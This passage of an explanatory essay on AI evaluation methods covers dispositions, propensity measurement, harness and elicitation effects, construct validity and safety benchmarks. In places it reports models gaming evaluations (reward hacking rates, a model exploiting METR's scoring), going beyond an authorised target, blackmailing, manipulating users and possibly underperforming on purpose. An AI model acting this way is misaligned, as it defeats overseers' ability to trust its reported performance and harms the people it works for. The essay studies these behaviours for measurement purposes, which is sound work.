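It is weaker where a decision depends on a rate or a sum. As Perrier notes, the tools of quantitative risk analysis assume variables of a known scale type, and an engineer who multiplies or averages ordinal numbers can get a result that depends on which numbers were chosen as labels. Assessments of AI developers are already starting to use rates. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, METR estimates that progress at the company has about doubled, and its benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. To the extent that the estimate relies on this index, it also depends on the convention about spacing. An estimate in units that people already share, such as the working hours a piece of research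 takes with and without AI, would not need that convention.

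## Capability, propensity and observed performance

Someone who calls a model capable of hacking, or prone to deceive its users, is making a claim about what it would do, including in situations that nobody has tried. A score records only what the model did. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) describe this difference using the philosophical concept of a disposition. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, but nobody can see that fragility while the glass is intact. In their account, capabilities and propensities are also dispositions, meaning stable features of a system that appear as behaviour only under certain conditions.

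Dispositions come in degrees, and people can compare the dispositions of two things that never faced the same test. Dispositions also need a causal basis. A glass breaks because of something about the glass together with the force of the blow. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that features of the situation cause the behaviour, though Voudouris and colleagues do not think the evaluator has to know the mechanism inside the system.

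### Demands and incentives

They write a disposition as a conditional probability:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer or a harmful act, $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, and $\theta$ stands for properties of the system that nobody can observe directly. The bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that this system will behave this way in this situation. The Rasch model is a simple case, with one number for the situation (the item's difficulty) and one for the system (its ability).

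Voudouris and colleagues describe a capability as a disposition that varies with demands, which are features of a situation that make a behaviour harder to carry out, like extra digits in a multiplication. A propensity is a disposition that varies with incentives, which are features that make the system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour. For example, a user might offer a moral justification for a dangerous request, or the prompt might hint that nobody is monitoring.

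In practice, one feature can belong to both families, although Voudouris and colleagues call them conceptually independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Making the task harder increases both the capability needed to complete it honestly and the incentive to go beyond the target.

Measuring a disposition takes three steps. The evaluator first hypothesises which features of the situation affect the behaviour. She then finds a way to measure those features independently of the system's performance, since otherwise "difficult" would just mean "whatever the system fails". Finally, she varies the features while keeping the system the same, and maps how the probability of the behaviour changes.

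Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. They suppose that success depends on the number of steps in a problem, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, all of which a tester can count before giving the problem to any system. Plotting success against these features gives a curve, or a surface if several vary. Success might drop sharply after a certain number of steps, or decline gradually as the numbers get longer.

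A hypothetical example shows why they prefer the curve to an average. Suppose a system solves 98% of two-step problems, 90% of four-step problems, 50% of eight-step problems and 6% of sixteen-step problems. It would score about 92% on a benchmark made up of 70% two-step, 20% four-step and 10% eight-step problems, but about 28% on one made up of 10% four-step, 30% eight-step and 60% sixteen-step problems. Someone could work out both scores from the curve, but couldn't work out one score from the other.

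Their second example is the propensity for honesty under pressure. The tester varies how well the user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of oversight, then records whether the system gives procedural advice that its rules disallow. This is an odd measure of honesty, because a system can lie about why it refuses or be truthful while complying. The design would be better suited to measuring a propensity to break safety rules.

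### Why common tests miss the curve

They illustrate their objection to benchmark averages with an analogy. Suppose that people without any theory of heat want to know the temperature of a cup of tea. They dip in several tubes of unknown liquid, each with one mark on it, then a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight indicators respond, so they announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more indicators, so the number does track temperature to some extent. But a different set of indicators would give a different number, and once the tea is hot enough to set off all eight, heating it further would not change the result.

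Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, finds real failures, but in a small set of situations that the testers picked because they expected trouble there. The results do not show whether the system misbehaves only under contrived provocation or also in many ordinary situations.

Voudouris and colleagues also object to item response models when the only evidence of difficulty is which systems failed. Two items can then have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and the model doesn't explain how to write a new item of a given difficulty. They add that a system's estimated ability shifts when other systems are added to the data. This complaint is too strong, because if the Rasch model fits, adding systems should not change the gap in estimated ability between two others, apart from statistical error. When the fit is poor, the estimates do depend on which systems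 and items the tester included.

They accept item response models that derive difficulty from a theory of the task. METR's human completion times only partly meet this standard, because they result from whatever makes a task hard for people without identifying it, and something else may make the task hard for a model.

### Attempts to measure propensities

Most published figures for propensities are rates over a fixed set of prompts. In OpenAI's test of scope, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports how often a model's replies contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It measures the effect on people separately, which is useful because a model can try to manipulate someone and fail. But these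 rates do not show how the behaviour would change under different incentives.

*PropensityBench* (2025) varies an incentive by testing models without pressure and under twelve rising levels of it, with messages that become more intense and come from more senior people. It also gives the harmful tool either a name that reveals the danger or one that sounds harmless. Results from these conditions could be used to plot a response curve, although the benchmark's default score uses only the highest pressure.

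The most developed attempt to give propensities their own mathematics comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More ability never hurts in an ordinary item response model, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. An adviser who avoids every risk does as badly as a reckless one. So each item gets a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the system does best when its propensity $\theta$ lies between them:

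$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first $\sigma$ rises as the propensity passes the lower limit, and the second falls as it passes the upper one. The slope $a$ sets how steep the rise and fall are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second $\sigma$ becomes 1 and the formula becomes the two-parameter model for capabilities.

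In one example, a system prefers red to blue and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The amount of money at stake therefore works as a measured incentive.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built a set of about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge). They kept the questions easy so that a lack of ability would not look like a propensity. GPT-4.1 assigned the limits to each item using a written rubric. They then ran twelve models with seven system prompts, which ranged from telling the model to lean strongly one way to telling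 it to lean strongly the other, and once with no such prompt.

In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the estimate and the prompt was at least 0.9. Correlations were weaker for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached that level and one was as low as 0.12. Checking that the estimate follows the prompt is necessary, but a model that simply follows instructions would pass the check, because the questions and the prompts were both based on the same team's idea of each propensity.

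In a harder check, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensity ratings slightly improved predictions of a model's performance on other tests, mostly unfamiliar ones. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first from 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands and then with propensity ratings added. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On questions where the model had to recognise that some had no answer, adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge) raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, the gain was 0.019 when the program had not trained on the benchmark and a negligible 0.0015 when it had.

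*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, a follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), extends the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, Machiavellianism and altruism, with 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote the items and recorded an intended range for each. GPT-5.1 then rated the items without seeing those ranges. Its range matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This comparison tests only whether two language models interpret the rubrics similarly. Romero and colleagues say the ranges have no ground truth, and they have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system.

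### What a failure shows

A system can do something if there is some way of getting it to do so. One genuine success proves that it has the ability, but a failure shows only that the tester's elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and effort used) did not bring the ability out.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much this matters. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow, let them submit answers repeatedly, and replaced the older parts of long sessions with summaries so the models could keep going.

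| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
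| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. Still, models clearly failed some tasks at the usual budgets because they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a fixed token budget may understate the capability of new models more than that of old ones.

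A model's performance can level off with one kind of help and still improve with another, so a flat curve does not prove that a tester has reached the limit of the model's ability. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but the success rate rose by 14.2 points between the first submission and the best one, and most of that gain came within three submissions.

The harness also affects scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels. Its score differed by 28 points between the best and worst harness excluding runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. Both of the better harnesses had the model plan before acting, but their tools also differed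 slightly from the third's, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

Readers of a published score often cannot tell how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, checks whether papers disclose settings such as reasoning effort, tools and prompting strategy. It warns that a paper can disclose all of these and still understate a model's capability because the prompts were poor.

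Positive results can also mislead, because a model can succeed by luck, by remembering a published answer or by cheating. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a model could submit up to 999 answers, and one correct answer was enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. Some of the larger gain probably comes from ruling out wrong answers, and a user who does not already know the right answer cannot provide that feedback. In their analysis of which tasks a model can do at all, McFadyen and colleagues required the model to solve a task in at least two independent runs.

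A model's failure at a task is decent evidence that it can't do the task when the tester has tried at least as hard as a determined user would, several different kinds of extra effort have stopped improving the results, and there is reason to think the model was not underperforming on purpose. Few published evaluations try to show all three.

The asymmetry is weaker for propensities. If a model blackmails someone in one run out of a thousand, the tester knows that blackmail can happen in that setting. But a propensity is how often and how readily a model does something, and one case is little evidence of either.

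### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness also raises the question of whether a disposition belongs to the model alone or to the model and harness together. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day, depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score reflects how efficiently a player completes them compared with people.

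ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models: it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. The two headline figures come from different levels of reasoning effort, so a fair comparison goes along the rows:

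| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the notes, which are kept for the next move.

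OpenAI had already complained about the benchmark's official harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it reasonably argues that this score is closer to what users get because its products run with these settings. ARC Prize replies that a truly general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and that a shared interface makes companies' scores comparable. It now publishes both scores.

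Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but a good part of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

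Nobody can test a model's weights (its trained parameters) without a harness, the software that feeds them input and acts on their output. In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, a tester can treat the harness as part of the situation, $\pi$, or as part of the system. In the first case, Astra's scores of 62.7% and 98.6% are two points on the response curve of one object, the weights. In the second, the scores belong to two different systems, and neither corrects the other.

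Voudouris and colleagues think there is no universally correct choice between testing a model alone and testing it with the software around it, but testers should state which they chose. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, but dropping the box tests the glass and the box together. Voudouris and colleagues want every evaluation to focus on the system that people use, and think safety evaluations may need to examine the base model more thoroughly. This is reasonable because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and in any harness.

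A score may partly reflect the harness rather than the model. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out, so it seems fair to attribute the result to the model's weights. By contrast, a harness that tells the model whether its answer is right gives it information it did not have. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

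### When one success is enough

A company deciding whether to release a model may not need all this. If its rules require stronger safeguards for any model that can take over a hardened operating system, and a model does so in a genuine test, the company can apply the rule without knowing what makes operating systems hard to attack. Voudouris and colleagues themselves accept that current tests are useful for narrow engineering purposes. They also admit that nobody yet knows which features of a problem make it hard for a language model, or which cues bring out deception, so waiting for a proper response curve would delay the company's decision for a long time.

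This reply is right about decisions to restrict a model, but it does not cover decisions to leave a model unrestricted. Those depend on the model being below the threshold, and the evidence for that is the model's failures on tests. Suppose two models both fail every test attack that takes ten steps, but one succeeds on 90% of eight-step attacks and the other has never completed more than three steps. A company that tested only ten-step attacks would get identical results for both, yet the first model might need only a better harness or a bigger budget to cross the threshold.

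The reply is even weaker for propensities. A company that releases a model wants it to avoid a certain behavior across millions of conversations, and no single run can demonstrate that. At best, the company can learn which incentives make the behavior more likely and by how much, then judge whether users are likely to create those incentives.

Some capabilities, such as making a working virus, are too dangerous to test directly. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous ones and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They say the main scientific challenge is finding features common to both kinds of task. If a dangerous task is hard because it requires something the harmless ones don't, such as laboratory skills that no written description conveys, the extrapolation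 could be badly wrong even if it fits the results on every harmless task well.

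## Whether a test measures what its name says

A response curve can show that a model's success falls as problems get longer, but it can't show whether those problems measure reasoning. A benchmark's name matters because readers generalise from it. Someone who hears that a colleague reasons well expects that colleague to cope with a tax form or a legal dispute, and Freiesleben warns that people expect the same of a language model with a high score on a reasoning benchmark. The model may have got that score by other means, such as remembering published answers.

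Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies a test's name, and three of their answers now have rival supporters in the debate about AI.

### Three accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. Anxiety, for example, might be whatever rises before an examination, goes with poor sleep and has little to do with vocabulary. A questionnaire measures anxiety to the extent that its scores show those relations.

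Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention to how people interpret and use test scores. On this inferential account, a particular interpretation or use of the scores, rather than the test itself, is valid if evidence and stated assumptions support it. The same vocabulary test might be a good basis for placing pupils in reading groups and a bad one for hiring adults. Messick also included the consequences of using the scores in judging validity.

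In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued for a stricter standard, that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes its liquid expand, and it would still measure temperature if temperature correlated with nothing else people cared about.

Shoe size is a case where these answers differ. Among primary school children, it correlates with reading, arithmetic and vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more. Under a loose network that required only those positive correlations, shoe size would count as a measure of reading ability. Borsboom would reject it, since differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size. For Kane, the answer would depend on what the school wanted to use the number for.

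### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that research on the capabilities of language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl. His argument has five premises:

1. The causal account requires a capability to exist in the model and to produce the scores. Researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole.
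2. Giving up words like "reasoning" until someone finds such a mechanism would be too restrictive, because the words help people describe and predict what models do.
3. Treating the capability as nothing more than the behaviour does not rescue the causal account. Success on syllogisms does not cause success on number sequences, so only a pattern of associations is left, and a network already describes that.
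4. The inferential account avoids the question of existence but offers little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself thought that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.
5. A network gives the construct a meaning without assuming anything about the model's insides. It is also easier to test on models than on people, because one model can sit a great many tests.

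Borsboom replies that correlations are never enough, however large, and that few psychological terms have a network of relations that fits only them. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would leave systematic correlations among its effects, so agreement with the network is at least necessary for validity. This is true, but an invalid measure, such as shoe size, can also meet some necessary conditions. A network's strictness depends on which relations it rules out, and the correlations among benchmarks, discussed below, suggest that requiring two scores to rise together is far too weak a test for language models.

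Followers of Messick and Kane have a more practical complaint, which Freiesleben partly concedes. He says his account would benefit from borrowing from theirs if attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. That shift has already happened for the most capable models, since companies base release decisions partly on test results. His argument is therefore strongest for researchers trying to settle what "reasoning" should mean, and weaker for a safety committee. He is open to combining the accounts, so that the network supplies the meaning, the inferential account covers use, and a causal explanation is added where someone finds one.

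### "Reasoning" under each account

Freiesleben starts building a network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used hierarchy of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning includes inductive tasks (continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks that require a search over several steps. The theory also predicts how reasoning relates to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

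The tester then writes a benchmark for each narrow task and checks it in three ways. The items should represent the task and be new to the model (content validity). Two independently built benchmarks of sequence continuation should agree (concurrent validity). Scores used to choose a model for a job should correlate with success at that job (criterion validity). The tester waits until the benchmarks pass these checks before combining the task scores into a weighted average called "reasoning" and looking for the relations that the theory predicts.

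An evaluator who follows Kane would start from the claim somebody wants to make, such as "this model can fill in our tax forms". She would need evidence that the scoring is right, that the model would do about as well on other items of the same kind, that success on the benchmark carries over to tax forms, and that the remaining errors are tolerable. She could establish all of this without deciding whether the model reasons. This illustrates Freiesleben's complaint, since the evaluator's argument doesn't depend on the word "reasoning" and she could equally well call the benchmark "Test R".

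On Borsboom's account, a tester would look inside the model for a state or process that differs between good and bad reasoners. Changing it should change success on syllogisms, sequences and planning together, but not on geography questions. This experiment is easier to imagine on a neural network than on a brain, because researchers can edit the network's numbers directly. If each task had its own mechanism, there would be no single attribute for a reasoning test to measure, however well the scores correlated.

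Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as Freiesleben says some studies suggest. This would contradict the network's prediction, but the cause could be either a bad benchmark or a human theory that does not fit language models. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because the field is still learning to build them. The evaluator with the tax forms would care only if filling them in takes working memory. Borsboom would treat the mismatch only as a clue about causes.

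### What 445 benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this evidence benchmark designers provide. The study began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, discarded those that were clearly off topic, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

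| What the benchmark papers do | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Choose at least some items to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% |
| Draw at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Use only items that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
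| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Some of the more favorable figures make the benchmarks look better than they are. Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concern something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues also accepted claims as evidence of validity when designers only suggested that their items captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

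The choice of questions can undermine a benchmark even when every answer key is correct. AIME, an American mathematics competition often reused as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but are less sure that it is evidence of "logical reasoning". The problems also require reading comprehension, and nobody has determined how much each skill contributes.

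The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which strongly influence release decisions. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, but readers have to trust that the test measures what its name says. The 16% figure is the hardest to excuse, because adding error bars takes little effort and requires no theory of reasoning.

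### Evidence from correlations

Two kinds of evidence can test Cronbach and Meehl's network. Convergent evidence shows that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant evidence shows that tests of different constructs agree less. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with FrontierMath scores, there is no reason to say that MATH measures mathematics in particular.

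Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share a format, even if they are meant to measure different abilities. To detect this, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested in 1959 measuring several traits, each by several methods. For example, a tester might set mathematics and history questions, each in a multiple-choice and a free-answer version. If multiple-choice mathematics scores correlate better with multiple-choice history scores than with free-answer mathematics scores, the multiple-choice scores mostly reflect skill at multiple choice.

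With many tests, researchers summarise the correlations by factor analysis. The basic model is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of one system's scores on $p$ tests, $f$ is a shorter list of $k$ unobserved factors, and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to each test, including error. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which say how strongly each factor affects each test. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. If two of them correlate much more strongly than that, the analyst needs another factor.

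In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst lets the data determine all the loadings and names the factors afterwards. In confirmatory analysis, she decides in advance which factor affects which test, and the model can fail to fit the data. Confirmatory analysis is closer to what Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, because the analyst specifies the network of relationships first.

### General ability or model size

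Human test scores nearly all correlate positively, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, *g*. Language models show the same pattern in two earlier studies that Kearns describes. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73. They first tried a confirmatory model based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but it did not fit acceptably. A model with a factor affecting every test did fit. They called this factor "artificial general ability", and it accounted for about 66% of the variation.

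Kearns suspects that this factor reflects a confounder, model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a statistical procedure that looks for what the scores have in common may simply find the number of parameters. People have no comparable design setting, and factor models of human abilities don't include one.

To test this, he took 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include counting objects, spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

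He then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects each capability and the capabilities affect the scores:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ says how strongly size affects each capability, and $\varepsilon$ is what size does not explain. He also replaced the usual straight-line relation between capabilities and scores with an S-curve that starts at the success rate of random guessing. The factors divided up the variation that they jointly explained as follows:

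| Version of the model | Shares of the largest factors |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line, without size | 72%, 16% |
| S-curve, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-curve, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns's own results do not support his conclusion that the general factor is illusory, a stand-in for size. The dominant factor broke up when he switched to the S-curve, before he added size, and adding size changed almost nothing. In the straight-line version, size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor ($R^2$ of 0.47). The parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train two models of equal size on very different amounts of text.

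A general ability could be real even if it is linked to model size, just as children's vocabulary is a real ability even though it grows with age. Larger models may do better at everything because size gives them some general ability, which is compatible with the structure of Kearns's own factor model. His factors can also correlate with one another, and in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory a correlation among broad abilities is the evidence for a general factor above them. The dispute remains open, but his thesis does establish that the number of factors and their relative importance depend on the curve the analyst assumes.

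Kearns's three main factors have a plausible interpretation. One rises early as models grow and affects counting and simple parsing, another affects logical deduction and sarcasm, and a third appears mostly in the largest models and affects tasks that require keeping track of changes. But he named these groups after seeing them. Every task was also multiple choice, so he could not separate ability from format as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

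He also tested whether his capability estimates predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. He fitted each method to the weaker 80% of models on that task and predicted the scores of the rest. His estimates had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

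### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if members with the same amount of the attribute can expect the same scores, whichever group they belong to:

$$p(x \mid f, \text{group}) = p(x \mid f)$$

Every comparison between a model and a person, or between two models, depends on the test measuring the same thing in both. Psychologists usually check this in stages. Suppose a score has the form $x = \tau + \lambda f + e$, where $\tau$ is the starting level, $\lambda$ is the loading, $f$ is the underlying factor and $e$ is error. They check whether the same factors appear in both groups, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the starting levels match.

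In an invented example, $\lambda$ is 10 for both people and models, but $\tau$ is 50 for people and 65 for models, because the models have seen similar questions before. A person with an ability of 1 and a model with an ability of −0.5 would both score 60, so anyone comparing only their scores would wrongly conclude that they were equally able. A gain of 10 points would still mean the same improvement in either group, but if the loadings ($\lambda$) also differed, gains would not be comparable either.

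The AIME example looks like a real failure of this kind. A student who solves competition problems can normally multiply larger numbers too, given time, so examiners lose little information about students by keeping the arithmetic easy, but doing so may hide a weakness in a model. The failure of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll structure in Ilić and Gignac's data is only weak evidence of the same problem, because they had no tests designed for the purpose and instead assigned existing benchmark tasks to human abilities based on the tasks' descriptions.

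Checking invariance properly requires a sample from each group, and it is unclear what a sample of language models represents. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. A result about "models" may therefore apply only to those on one leaderboard in one year.

Kearns and Freiesleben draw opposite lessons. Kearns thinks it misguided to carry over a whole theory of human cognition and prefers to build capabilities up from the data on models. Freiesleben would start with the human theory and revise it, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its ordinary meaning. But the more he has to revise the theory to fit the models, the weaker his reason for starting with human psychology becomes. Capabilities built from model data alone might predict well, but nobody would yet have a reason to call any of them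 "reasoning".

Two models' scores can also fail to be comparable for more mundane reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, describes independent capability tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in which safety filters blocked some questions before the model received them. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the question to the older model. The resulting "coding" or "science" score depends on the strictness of the filter as well as the ability of Fable 5, and sometimes on the ability of the other model. It is therefore not comparable with the score of a model that received every question, though a buyer may well want it because it reflects what the product delivers.

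### Contamination and exploitable scoring

If a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them, which is called contamination, the model can score well by recalling answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, which probably means that contamination had raised their scores on the originals.

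Even honest developers can't fully keep test questions out of their training data, because they train on vast amounts of text and popular questions get copied and discussed all over the internet. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version of the problem that doesn't require a leak. When a whole field tries to improve on one benchmark, researchers keep the techniques that raise its score, and those techniques gradually become specialised to it. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers keep some questions secret, check whether models have already seen the questions, and generate new ones where possible.

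A model can also exploit the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. AI researchers call this reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives figures from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured how often models did this in 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, had a rate of 62.8% and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, had one of 50.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did it only 0.8% of the time.

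With differences this large, a benchmark with a loophole may measure different things in the three models. Gemini's score could reflect the loophole, while Astra's would mostly reflect the task. Gray Swan's own measure is also ambiguous, because a low rate could mean that a model leaves loopholes alone or that it fails to find them. Telling these apart would take a separate test that asks the model to find the loophole.

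### Safety scores that track capability

Discriminant evidence matters even more for safety benchmarks. A company that reports rising safety scores wants readers to conclude that its safety work succeeded, but the scores might have risen because the model became more capable overall.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, examined this possibility. They summarised each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks in one number, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Then they correlated that number with scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores rose closely with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements about short scenarios. Other safety scores showed little relation to capability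 or fell as capability rose. On WMDP, where knowing less about weapons counts as safer, more capable models scored as less safe.

The TruthfulQA result makes sense because a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer misconceptions, whether or not its developer did anything to make it honest. Ren, Basart and colleagues worried that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and wanted designers of safety benchmarks to report how strongly each one correlates with capability.

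A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety. Recognising a disguised request for a poison takes some intelligence, so a more capable model may be safer in that respect. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation across models even if the benchmark measured only the effects of that training. But the correlation does mean that a higher score can't be attributed to safety work without further evidence.

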